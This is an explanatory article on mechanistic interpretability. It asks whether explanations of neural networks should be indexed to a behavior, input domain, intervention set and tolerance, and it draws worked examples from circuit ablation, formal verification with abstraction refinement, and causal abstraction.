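# Should mechanistic explanations of AI models be indexed to the behavior being checked?

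## What does it mean to tie an explanation of a model to one behavior?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Researchers record what happens inside the network, interfere with it and watch the results, then try to describe the computation in a simpler form that a person can follow. Any such description leaves things out, and researchers disagree about whether it can be right about the network in general or only about one behavior, on certain inputs and to within a certain margin.

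### Networks, circuits and ablation

A neural network consists of many units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier units, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes on the result, called an *activation*. The computation forms a graph, with the units as nodes and the connections as edges. For a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, researchers usually draw a coarser graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which rework the information at a single position.

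Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and activations account for everything it does. But a list of a hundred million multiplications teaches people little. Geiger and colleagues want an algorithm that people can understand and that is also a faithful simplification of the details. An *abstraction* is a simpler model that stands in for a detailed one, together with the map that relates the two.

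A common simplification is the *circuit*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subset of the nodes and edges in a network's graph that jointly contribute to a particular behavior. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), the most studied circuit is in the language model GPT-2. The behavior is completing sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the right name, "Anna". The claim is that a particular group of attention heads produces this behavior and that the rest of the model matters little to it.

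To test a claim like that, researchers *ablate* the rest of the network. They run the model but overwrite the activations outside the circuit, so those components can no longer respond to the sentence. The replacement may be zero, the component's average activation over many sentences, or its activation from a run on another sentence. If the model still prefers "Anna" to "Tom" about as strongly as before, the circuit passes the test. *Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit, or any other explanation, reproduces the model, by a stated measure on stated inputs.

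### Four things the claim can name

Calling an explanation "faithful" requires saying what it is faithful to. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, write that an explanation has to agree, in a way that others can check, either with the model itself or with "the specific behavioral property it targets". These are very different demands. No simplification agrees with the model in every respect, since it would then contain all of the model's detail. A simplified explanation therefore has to claim less than "this is how the model works", and a researcher can narrow the claim in four places.

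The most obvious thing to tie an explanation to is the behavior. Circuit researchers usually name a *target behavior*, a task or pattern of outputs that they define with a dataset and a score. In the practice Barez and colleagues describe, a circuit counts as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. Recovery can be partial, such as nine-tenths of the score. A *property* is stricter because it is a precise statement about the model's behavior that is either true or false, such as "the output never exceeds 1".

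The claim also has an *input domain*, the set or distribution of inputs it covers. A test on sentences about passing the salt supports a claim about sentences of that kind. Extending the claim further requires an extra argument. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says this argument has to rule out rival internal explanations that would also succeed on the test but fail on the wider objective.

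The claim can also specify the *allowed interventions*, the kinds of interference under which the explanation is supposed to keep matching the network. This choice changes what the explanation is about, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction leaves open which interventions a researcher should evaluate. Miller and colleagues give the GPT-2 circuit as an example. Ablating with zeros removes everything a component contributes, including whatever signals that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes the test has to include the machinery for that decision. Ablating with averages preserves whatever stays constant across the sentences, so the circuit only has to pick the right name, given that some name comes next. The same list of sentences can therefore test two different tasks, depending on the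 ablation.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measured how much the agreement between a network and a simplified version of it can depend on the test. The network recognized handwritten digits, and the simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial replaced some activations in one network with their values on a different image (an interchange intervention), made the matching replacement in the other, and checked whether both predicted the same digit. When each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed on about 98 percent of trials. When the chance was 50 percent, they agreed on about 56 percent. The networks were the same in both cases, and a reader could not have predicted the lower figure from the higher one alone.

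The last item is the *tolerance*, which is how far, or how often, the explanation may disagree with the network and still count as valid. Circuit researchers need a generous one, since Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behavior. A tolerance also requires a way to measure disagreement. In another of Asiaee's tests, fidelity under the harsh swaps was 0.67 when measured by counting mismatched predictions and 0.58 when measured by comparing output probabilities. Under mild swaps, the choice of measure made no detectable difference.

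An *indexed explanation* is one whose claim names all four: the property or target behavior, the input domain, the allowed interventions and the tolerance.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy network shows what each of these does. Let ReLU(z) be the function that returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, a common rule for the units of real networks. Take a network with one input x, three hidden units and the output

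N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) + 0.1·ReLU(x−10).

When x is below 0, the first two terms are both 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is active, so together they give x. Above 1, they give x − (x−1), which is always 1. The third term has a small weight and is 0 until x passes 10, so someone studying this network might well drop it and say that the network computes E(x), which is x clipped to between 0 and 1.

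Whether E is a valid explanation of N depends on what one wants to conclude from it. The property "the output is never below 0" holds for E by construction. N(x) is E(x) plus 0.1·ReLU(x−10), and this extra term is never negative, so N is never below E. The property therefore holds for N at every x. Proving this requires no test runs, and the only fact it requires about the term E leaves out is its sign.

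The property "the output never exceeds 1" also holds for E at every x, but it fails for N, since N(20) = 20 − 19 + 0.1·10 = 2. Knowing that the omitted term is never negative doesn't help establish an upper limit, because adding a positive term could push the output above it. When x is at most 10, however, the omitted term is 0, so N and E are equal and the property holds for N too.

| Statement about the output | Holds of E | Holds of N for every x | Holds of N when x ≤ 10 |
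|---|---|---|---|
| It is never below 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| It never decreases as x grows | yes | yes | yes |
| It never exceeds 1 | yes | no, N(20) = 2 | yes |
| It stays constant once x has passed 1 | yes | no, N(10) = 1 and N(20) = 2 | yes |

The same simplification works for one property on all inputs but for another on only some of them. A researcher who tested E only on inputs from 0 to 10 would have found perfect agreement, and more tests in that range would never have revealed the third unit.

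The tolerance also matters. The gap between N and E is 0.1·ReLU(x−10), so if an error of 0.5 is acceptable, E is good up to x = 15. Researchers more often report an average error. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 12, the average gap is less than 0.02, but N exceeds 1 on every input above 10, which is one input in six. A small average error is therefore weak support for a claim that a model never does something. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use an explanation in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

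Interventions are the least intuitive of the four. On x = 3, N and E both give 1. Overwriting the network's third unit with 0 leaves the output unchanged. Overwriting it with 2.5, its average over inputs spread evenly from 0 to 20, raises the output to 1.25. Overwriting it with 10, its value at x = 20, raises the output to 2. The output changes even though the input is still 3, well inside the safe range. If the claim for E covers interventions inside the network, the replacement values must therefore also come from runs on inputs of 10 or less. The third unit is then 0 in every run, and N and E match exactly again, whichever units one swaps.

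### Three theses that are easy to run together

The claim that explanations should be indexed to a behavior can mean any of three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The mildest is the *reporting thesis* that researchers should state the four items when they publish an explanation. It has wide support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, asks researchers to specify the behavior and input distribution, the questions the explanation has to answer (including questions about interventions), the kinds of explanation they considered, and the measure of error. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. The evaluation protocol of Barez and colleagues also begins by defining the scope. Few researchers seem to do this in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to screen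 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, and found that only 11 percent formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. The figure is rough, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own reading in 88 percent of a sample of just 25, but an error rate of that size would still leave most of the papers without a formal definition.

The *relative-validity thesis* goes further. It holds that "this explanation is valid" is incomplete in the way "Anna is taller" is, and becomes true or false only once the four items are specified. Miller and colleagues conclude something similar about circuits, that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a best circuit because the ablation method partly determines the task. Philosophers of science also treat a mechanism as a mechanism *for* something. The standard definition, as Williams, Oldenburg and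 colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, is a set of entities and activities organized to produce or maintain a phenomenon.

The most ambitious claim is the *no-further-fact thesis*, which says that beyond all the indexed explanations, there is no fact about what the model's real mechanism is. Both sides accept that N has three hidden units with particular weights, and that GPT-2 has particular weights too. They disagree about whether facts about the network make one simplified description of it the correct one. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is "One True Decomposition" of a network and favor using several, each suited to a different aim. By contrast, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as a search for explanations that are, among other things,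 "ontic", a philosopher's term for explanations that cite what is really there in the system.

The toy network makes a good case for relative validity, at least for any simplification that drops a part that sometimes matters, but it doesn't support the no-further-fact thesis. A realist can accept every entry in the table and still maintain that the network really computes the three-term sum, and that E is a convenient approximation to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position in between. It denies that a network has a single correct explanation, but treats which explanation is best as an objective question once the task is fixed.

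Even that may be too strong, if "best" suggests that only one explanation will remain. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that many incompatible explanations can satisfy the same criteria for the same behavior. Naming the four items makes a claim definite enough to check, but several rival claims may pass the same check.

Three research fields have developed standards for judging simplifications. Formal verification researchers, who prove statements about programs and other systems, ask whether a property that holds of the simplified model must also hold of the original. Causal abstraction researchers ask whether the simplified model and the original respond alike to matching interventions on their internal parts. Circuit researchers measure how closely the components they kept reproduce the network's behavior on a chosen dataset.

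## How does formal verification build a simplified model for one property?

In model checking, one of the main methods in formal verification, a computer looks for violations of a stated property by searching every state that a program, chip or other system can reach. A *state* is a complete record of the system's memory at one moment, and most systems have far too many to search. A chip with 500 one-bit memory cells can have up to 2^500 states, a number with 151 digits.

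The usual remedy is to search a smaller model, built so that a proof about it also holds for the original. Clarke, Grumberg and Long described a way to do this in *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994), but choosing a good small model still usually required someone with insight into the design. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the choice in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). Their program starts with a crude model and adds detail only where that model gives a false alarm.

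### Grouping states

A system can be represented as a graph, with an arrow from one state to another wherever the system can make that step. To simplify the graph, a researcher assigns every state to a group, and each group becomes a single state of the smaller model. The researcher must then decide which arrows to draw between the groups.

Clarke and colleagues use a rule called *existential abstraction*. One group has an arrow to another if at least one state in the first has an arrow to at least one state in the second. A group is a possible starting point if at least one of its states is.

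Under this rule, every run of the real system has a matching run in the small model, because each step between two states has a corresponding arrow between their groups. The small model may also have runs that the real system cannot produce, since a run can enter a group at one member and leave by an arrow that belongs to another. The small model is therefore, by design, an *over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything the original can do and possibly more.

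This is enough for universal properties, which make a claim about all runs, such as "no run ever reaches a crash". If every run of the small model has a universal property, then every real run has it too, because each real run has an image in the small model. Clarke and colleagues prove this on the condition that the basic facts the property mentions are the same throughout each group. For example, if the property mentions an alarm, the alarm must be either on in every state of a group or off in every state.

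The theorem doesn't work in reverse, because a run that violates the property in the small model may be one that the real system can't perform. Clarke and colleagues call such a run a *spurious counterexample*.

### A traffic light

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that starts at red, turns green, then yellow, then red again, and repeats this cycle forever. The small model puts green and yellow into one group called "go". It has an arrow from red to go, because red leads to green, and an arrow from go to red, because yellow leads to red. It also has an arrow from go to itself, because green leads to yellow.

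The real light always returns to red. The small model, however, has a run that goes from red to go and then stays at go forever by repeatedly taking the arrow from go to itself. That arrow represents the real light's change from green to yellow, which can happen only once per cycle. A model checker would therefore report a spurious violation of "the light always returns to red".

The same small model is enough to check a different property, that red is never immediately followed by red, because this doesn't require distinguishing green from yellow. The small model has no arrow from red to itself, so the property holds there and, by the theorem, also holds for the real light.

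| Statement | Small model | Real light | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is never followed at once by red | true | true | universal, so the proof carries over |
| The light always returns to red | false | true | the counterexample is spurious |
| Some run gets from red back to red in two steps | true | false | not universal, so nothing carries over |
| Yellow is always followed by red | can't be stated | true | the small model doesn't distinguish yellow from green |

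The theorem guarantees soundness for every universal property that the small model can express, so any such property that holds in the small model also holds for the light. It is therefore a little misleading to say that the small model is valid for only one property. But it may lack the detail needed to prove some of these properties, so its sufficiency has to be judged one property at a time.

### From false alarms to a better model

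To form the program's starting groups, Clarke and colleagues collect the conditions that appear in the property or the system, such as "x is less than y", and put two states in the same group if each condition is either true in both or false in both. In one of their examples, x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine possible pairs fall into five groups. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) are in the same group, for instance, because x equals y in both and y is 2 in neither. The program can also leave out variables whose connection to the property is more distant than a limit the user sets.

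An older method by Kurshan, which Clarke and colleagues describe, keeps the components closest to the property and lets all the others take any value at any time. A property proved this way holds no matter what the omitted components actually do. An ablation in circuit research, by contrast, shows only how the remaining components behave with one particular replacement for the omitted ones.

Once it has a small model, the program runs an ordinary model checker on it. If the property holds, the work is finished. If it doesn't, the checker produces a counterexample, which the program tries to reproduce in the original system.

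Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with 12 states in four groups of three: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and 10 to 12. The counterexample passes through the four groups in order. The program starts with states 1, 2 and 3 and works out which states the system can really reach at each step. It can reach 4, 5 and 6 in the second group but only 9 in the third, and no arrow leads from 9 into the fourth. The system can't complete the path, so the counterexample is spurious.

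The place where it breaks off also shows what is wrong with the grouping. State 7 has an arrow into the fourth group, but the system can't reach it. The system can reach state 9, which has no such arrow. Grouping the two states together gives the model a path that the system doesn't have. The program therefore splits the group to separate 7 from 9, which removes this counterexample, and runs the checker again. Adding detail back in this way is called *refinement*.

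State 8 can go on either side, since the system can't reach it and it has no arrow into the fourth group. In a system with many variables, such leftover states make the best split hard to find. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest refinement, the one that removes the counterexample with the fewest new groups, is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does this quickly in every case. Without leftover states, the problem is easy. Their program puts all leftover states on the same side as 7 and accepts a model that may be larger than necessary. The final model therefore depends partly on a rule of thumb, and a different rule could produce a different model that proves the same property.

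Splitting must eventually stop, because once every state has its own group, the model is the original system. For properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops, the program always ends with either a proof or a real violation. The real traffic light can follow the spurious run through red, green and yellow, but then it must return to red. Splitting "go" restores the three original colors, so the model that proves "the light always returns to red" is no simpler than the light.

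The method does much better on large designs, where most of the detail has nothing to do with the property. Clarke and colleagues tried it on a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. The company's engineers had already simplified the design by hand, from about 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600, but it still had about 350 variables. Two leading model checkers failed to verify it. Their program abstracted 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unknown error. On a smaller benchmark, a PCI bus design with ten properties to check, the program took less than a quarter of the time one of those checkers needed.

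Someone who mainly wants to find errors may prefer a model that leaves out some of the system's behavior instead of adding to it. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003), a longer account of the same work, calls this under-approximation and contrasts it with over-approximation. Every run of an under-approximation is also a run of the real system, so any violation found is real, but finding none does not prove that the system satisfies the property. The right simplification therefore depends on the property and on whether one wants to prove or refute it.

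### A small model that preserves many properties at once

Verification researchers also have a stricter standard, *bisimulation*, which doesn't require choosing a particular property. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and each can match any step the other makes, with the two ending up in states that are again bisimilar. Merging only bisimilar states gives a smaller model that satisfies exactly the same properties in the standard temporal logics as the original, whether those properties are about some runs or all runs. The smaller model therefore produces no spurious counterexamples and doesn't need refining.

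The drawback is that bisimulation often doesn't shrink the model much. Suppose the traffic light's states are labeled only as red or not red. Green and yellow have the same label, but yellow can turn red in one step and green can't, so they aren't bisimilar, and the smallest bisimilar model keeps all three states. Bisimulation removes only detail that never affects the labels, such as a maintenance counter that has no effect on the colors.

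Bisimulation is the closest thing in verification to a generally valid simplification, but its validity still depends on the choice of labels. If the light had a bright green and a dim green that led to the same next steps, a bisimilar model whose only label is "red" could merge them. That model could be used to answer any question about when the light is red, but not questions about brightness.

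### Merging the units of a neural network

The simplest neural networks compute their output in a single pass, so they have no runs to follow. A verifier for such a network typically checks whether any input in a given region makes the output exceed some limit. As with chips, this gets much harder as the network grows. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, make the network smaller by merging units in a way that never lowers its output. If the smaller network's output stays within the limit, the original's must too.

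Merging arbitrary units wouldn't guarantee this, since a single unit may raise the output through one connection and lower it through another. The method therefore first splits each hidden unit into up to four copies, which keep the same incoming weights and divide up the outgoing connections. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and increasing the copy's value can move the output in only one direction. The new network computes the same function as the old one but may have four times as many hidden units.

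The method can then merge two units of the same kind in the same layer. It adds their outgoing weights. For each incoming connection, it keeps the larger of the two weights if the units raise the output, and the smaller if they lower it. The values that arrive from earlier ReLU units are never negative, so a larger weight can't produce a smaller sum. The merged unit's value is therefore at least as high as both original values if the units raise the output, and at least as low as both if they lower it. Either way, the merge never lowers the network's output.

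*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. One input x feeds two hidden units with weights 10 and 1, and these feed the output with weights 3 and 4. When x is positive, the output is 3·10x + 4·x = 34x. Both hidden units raise the output. Merging them gives one unit with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 3 + 4 = 7, so the merged network computes 70x.

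Suppose x lies between 20 and 21. The original output then lies between 680 and 714, and the merged output between 1,400 and 1,470. The merged network's range is enough to prove that the original never exceeds 1,500, but not that it never exceeds 800, although that is also true. A verifier would offer x = 20 as a counterexample to the bound of 800 because the merged network gives 1,400 there. This counterexample is spurious, since the original gives 680. Refinement splits the merged unit, which in this tiny case restores the original network.

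Proving a lower limit, that the output never falls below some number, requires a different merged network, one whose output is never higher than the original's. Taking the smaller incoming weight, 1 instead of 10, gives such a network, which computes 7x.

| Network | Output for x between 20 and 21 | What it can prove about the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 34x | 680 to 714 | everything |
| Merged with the larger weight, 70x | 1,400 to 1,470 | upper limits of 1,470 or more |
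| Merged with the smaller weight, 7x | 140 to 147 | lower limits of 140 or less |

Both merged networks are bad approximations in the ordinary sense. The function 70x is more than twice as large as the function it replaces, and it would score poorly on any measure of average agreement. It still proves an upper limit of 1,500 because all its errors are overestimates. The clipped function in the earlier toy example had a tiny average error but couldn't prove an upper limit for all inputs. Average accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether a simplification is useful for a proof.

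In larger networks, a refinement can restore part of the detail. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) merges two pairs of hidden units in a network with two inputs. On the input (3,1), the original network outputs −6 and the merged network outputs 6. Splitting one of the merged pairs lowers the output to 1. Suppose the property is that the output on (3,1) stays below 5. The merged network's violation is spurious, and this one refinement removes it. The refined output is still 7 too high, but the property is settled, so no further refinement is needed.

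The claim has to name its input because the same network gives 9 on (0,1), so "the output stays below 5" is false if it covers both inputs. The paper's example uses a limit of 14 for inputs between 0 and 1. The merged network gives 16 on (0,1), which is another false alarm.

### How well it works

Elboher and colleagues tested their 2019 method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 310 units, 300 of them hidden. One test checked two properties on every network. Another checked each network at 20 inputs for robustness, meaning that slight changes to an input don't change the advice. In both tests, the researchers compared an existing verifier, Marabou, with a version of it that works on merged networks, and stopped any query after 20 hours.

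| | Two properties per network | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 seconds | 15.07 seconds |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
| Average size of the merged network at the end | 385 units | 104 units |

The median times cover only the queries that both versions solved. Merging was far faster on those, but in the robustness test it failed on 88 more queries than Marabou alone. In the test with two properties, the merged networks on which the verifier reached an answer were on average larger than the originals. The initial splitting can turn 300 hidden units into 1,200, and repeated refinement had restored many of them. These networks were still easier to verify, so an easier model does not always have fewer parts. Elboher and colleagues suggest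 that this is because many of the original units remained merged.

The program can start with a very crude model by merging everything it can, which leaves at most four units in each hidden layer, or 24 hidden units in an ACAS Xu network. This was almost always faster than a more careful start, where the program stops merging once the property fails on a few sample inputs. Elboher and colleagues had expected the careful start to work better.

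Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, found the growth in size to be a serious weakness. In their own robustness tests on ACAS Xu, the 2019 method ended with an average of 684 to 887 hidden units, depending on the settings. Their method, which splits each unit into only two copies, ended with 210 to 271. With the largest input changes, it solved 886 of 900 queries, while the two versions of the 2019 method solved 233 and 327.

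Liu and colleagues can also remove a unit by fixing it at a constant value. This is an ablation, but they choose the value differently from circuit researchers. They first compute limits on the values the unit can take within the input region. If the unit raises the output, they fix it at its upper limit, and if it lowers the output, at its lower limit. This value is the worst one for the property, so if the property still holds, it holds for whatever value the unit takes on those inputs.

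On a network of 512 hidden units that recognizes handwritten digits, this method cut Marabou's average time by as much as 86 percent, from 7,085 seconds to 972. On the easiest set of problems, it was slower than Marabou alone, taking 100 seconds instead of 60. The largest network tested has 600 hidden units and classifies small color pictures. On the hardest set of 12 problems for that network, this method solved 7 within ten hours, while Marabou alone solved none.

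When a merged network gives a false alarm, the verifier normally starts over on the refined network. Elboher and colleagues (2022) instead reuse some of the earlier results, so the verifier can skip parts of the search that it has already shown to be safe. This reduced the number of unfinished queries from 125 to 102 out of 1,080.

Cohen and colleagues adjust the property along with the network. In their example, the merged output is always at least 1,400 and the original output at most 714, so the merged output exceeds the original by at least 686. To prove that the original stays below 800, it's enough to show that the merged output stays below 800 + 686 = 1,486, which it does. With this change, their program finished 2,674 queries on ACAS Xu and on digit-recognition networks with 144 to 320 hidden units, while the 2019 method finished 1,618.

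The merged networks are probably not the reason for that improvement. In the example, the figure of 714 already proves, without a merged network, that the original never exceeds 800. The same is true in general. Let c be the limit, u the computed upper bound on the original output and l the computed lower bound on the merged output. When l is above u, the adjusted limit is c + l − u. The merged output is never below l, so it can stay within the adjusted limit only if u is no greater than c, in which case u already proves the property. Much of the gain may therefore come from computing good bounds on the original network.

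A verifier is itself a program and may have bugs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. They divide the proof into two parts. The first shows that the merged network has the property, and some verifiers can already produce this part. The second shows that the merged network is an over-approximation of the original, and the paper gives rules for proving this.

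These rules apply to a form of merging that calculates the range of values each unit can take on the given inputs, removes units with similar ranges, and adds their possible contribution to the next layer as an interval. For example, if a removed unit varies between 0.09 and 0.11 and has an outgoing weight of −5, its contribution becomes the interval from −0.55 to −0.45. The merged network then produces a range of outputs that is certain to contain the original output for the given inputs. Other inputs could push a removed unit outside its range, so the guarantee does not cover them. Elboher and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress and report no experiments.

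### What the simplified model explains

These methods strongly support one kind of indexing. The researcher has to state the property and the input region before building the model, because the construction depends on them. A merged network built to prove an upper limit may overestimate the original network's output by any amount, but it must not underestimate it on any input. A lower limit requires the reverse, and a stricter limit may require more detail.

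The theorems compare the two systems only when they run normally, however, so the guarantee doesn't cover interventions that overwrite an internal value. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, setting the original network's first hidden unit to 0 at x = 20 gives an output of 80. The merged network has no separate counterpart to that unit, and setting its only hidden unit to 0 gives an output of 0. This is below 80, so the merged network is no longer an upper limit. People therefore can't use a model like this to find what each part of the original network contributes.

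The merged units may also have no clear meaning, so even a very small merged network could be as hard to interpret as the full one. In one version of the 2019 method, the program merges units whose incoming weights are close, which keeps the error down. It doesn't check whether the units respond to similar input features or play similar roles. The merged unit may take some of its incoming weights from one original unit and some from the other, so it may resemble neither.

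A finished model helps us understand the system by showing which distinctions the proof did not need. These depend on the property being checked. Checking whether red can follow red does not require distinguishing green from yellow, but proving that the light always returns to red does. For the ACAS Xu networks, a proof of robustness could often treat large numbers of units as interchangeable. However, a distinction that remains in the final model may not have been necessary, because the program refines the model by rule of thumb.

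It is also unclear how far the approach extends to the models that most interpretability researchers study. One obstacle is size. GPT-2 has more than a hundred million weights, while the networks in these experiments have a few hundred hidden units. Another is that merging by maximum and minimum requires knowing in advance whether each unit raises or lowers the output. In a transformer, attention heads multiply activations by one another, so an increase in one activation can raise the output on some inputs and lower it on others, and splitting units by the signs of their weights doesn't separate the two cases. A verifier also needs an exact statement of the property, such as "the output never exceeds 800," and no one has an equally exact statement of what it would mean for a language model never to deceive its user.

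## What does causal abstraction require of an explanation?

Causal abstraction requires each variable in an explanation to stand for something inside the network. Changing the variable must have the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Verifiers can prove a limit on a network's output without this correspondence, by building a merged network in which no part corresponds to a part of the original.

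### Two routes to the same state

Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and its explanation as causal models. A *causal model* is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are the units and the rules are weighted sums and ReLUs. In an explanation, a variable might be whether two shapes are the same. A researcher intervenes on a variable by replacing its rule with a fixed value and recomputing everything that depends on it.

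An *alignment map* connects the two models. It sorts the network's units into separate groups, one for each variable of the explanation, and sets aside any units that the explanation leaves out. It also translates each group's activations into a value of the corresponding variable.

Call the network L and the explanation H. Let τ be the function that translates a complete state of L into a state of H, and ω the function that translates interventions. H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

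τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i).

Causal abstraction requires two procedures to lead to the same state. In the first, a researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result into the terms of the explanation. In the second, the researcher translates the intervention and carries it out on the explanation. Supplying an input also counts as an intervention, so the explanation must at least give the right outputs on the inputs it covers.

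### Scoring an explanation by hand

In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a network receives two pairs of shapes and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious explanation has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and an output that compares them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a version small enough to work out by hand. The inputs x1 to x4 can each be 0 or 1. The first layer has four units, which compute ReLU(x1−x2), ReLU(x2−x1), ReLU(x3−x4) and ReLU(x4−x3). Let a be the sum of the first two and b the sum of the last two. Then a is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and b does the same for the second pair. The rest of the network computes

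ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99·(a + b)).

This is 0 when a and b are equal and 0.01 when they differ, so an output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no".

We can test the explanation on the input (1,1,0,1), where only the second pair fails to match and the answer is "no". We then replace the first two units with their values on another input, (0,1,0,0), where the first pair doesn't match. This makes a equal to 1, the same as b, and the answer becomes "yes". Making the same change in the explanation sets "the first pair matches" to false, which also turns "no" into "yes".

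*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the explanation give the same output. In this example it is 100 percent. Suppose a researcher mistakenly aligns "the first pair matches" with the first unit only. The explanation still gives the right answer on all 16 inputs, so ordinary tests of its outputs won't reveal the mistake, but swaps will. For each first pair in the source (the input that supplies the new value), the table shows how many of the four possible first pairs in the run that receives the value lead to agreement. The second pair doesn't affect the count.

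| First pair in the source | Value in the explanation | Agreement when swapping both units | Agreement when swapping only the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | match | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| (1,1) | match | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| (1,0) | no match | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| (0,1) | no match | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All | | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The faulty alignment scores 69 percent. Most of the errors come from (0,1), because the researcher left out the second unit, which registers that mismatch.

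Geiger and colleagues built their own version with three shapes so that the explanation would match exactly, and they confirmed the match with code. This version has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a receiving run and one source, or 531,441 when the two variables take their values from different sources. A language model has too many combinations to test them all, so researchers can only test a sample.

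### What the score depends on

The researcher chooses the explanation's variables. A coarser explanation of the same network, with a variable for only the first pair and a single step from that variable to the answer, would also score 100 percent.

The score also depends on which inputs and swaps are used. If the pair (0,1) never occurs, the second unit is always 0 and the faulty alignment scores 100 percent too. Geiger and colleagues point out that if both runs use the same input, the score reduces to ordinary accuracy, which is perfect for both alignments here.

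Most real networks don't agree exactly with a proposed explanation, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses a measure of how far apart two states are, a probability distribution over interventions, a way of summarizing the results and a cutoff. In one of their examples, the error is 10 whenever the last digits of two numbers add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. The average error is 4.5, the largest error is 10, and agreement is exact in 55 percent of cases. With an error cutoff of 5, a researcher would accept this explanation using the average but reject the same explanation using the maximum.

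These choices correspond closely to the four parts of an indexed explanation. A researcher must make them to apply the theory, but the theory doesn't determine which ones are right.

### How this differs from proving a property

An over-approximation is allowed to err on the safe side, as the merged network did when it computed 70x instead of 34x. Exact causal abstraction requires the two models to agree, so the merged network would fail even without an intervention.

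An exact abstraction that covers every input is therefore a strong result. Any statement about the explanation's outputs is then true of the network's translated outputs, and the reverse also holds. But it says nothing about detail that the translation discards. The equality network's output translates into "yes" or "no", so the explanation can't settle whether the number behind a "no" ever exceeds 0.005. (It does, since that number is 0.01.)

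An approximate abstraction is much weaker for this purpose because, as with a small average error, the score doesn't show where the errors fall or whether they are in the safe direction.

Geiger and colleagues treat abstract interpretation, a standard method for analyzing programs, as a special case of causal abstraction. This fits when the simplified program tracks the original exactly, but program analysts usually settle for an over-approximation.

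### Simplifying around one chosen variable

A researcher can derive an explanation from the network instead of guessing one and testing it. To do this, they choose a variable to explain and remove detail that doesn't help determine it. Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment breaks down into three operations. *Marginalization* removes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects. *Variable merging* combines several variables into one, and *value merging* treats several values of a variable as the same.

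Which values can be merged depends on the effect one wants to explain. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird is trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. One can therefore merge all shades of red when explaining the pecking, but not when explaining the color in a photograph of the target.

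Geiger and colleagues also simplify a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden units compute ReLU(x1−x2), ReLU(x2−x1) and ReLU(x1+x2), and the output is half their sum. For the inputs 3 and 5, the units are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. They marginalize the third unit and merge the first two into one variable that records only which input is larger. In the resulting explanation, the output is the first number if it is at least as large as the second, and otherwise the second.

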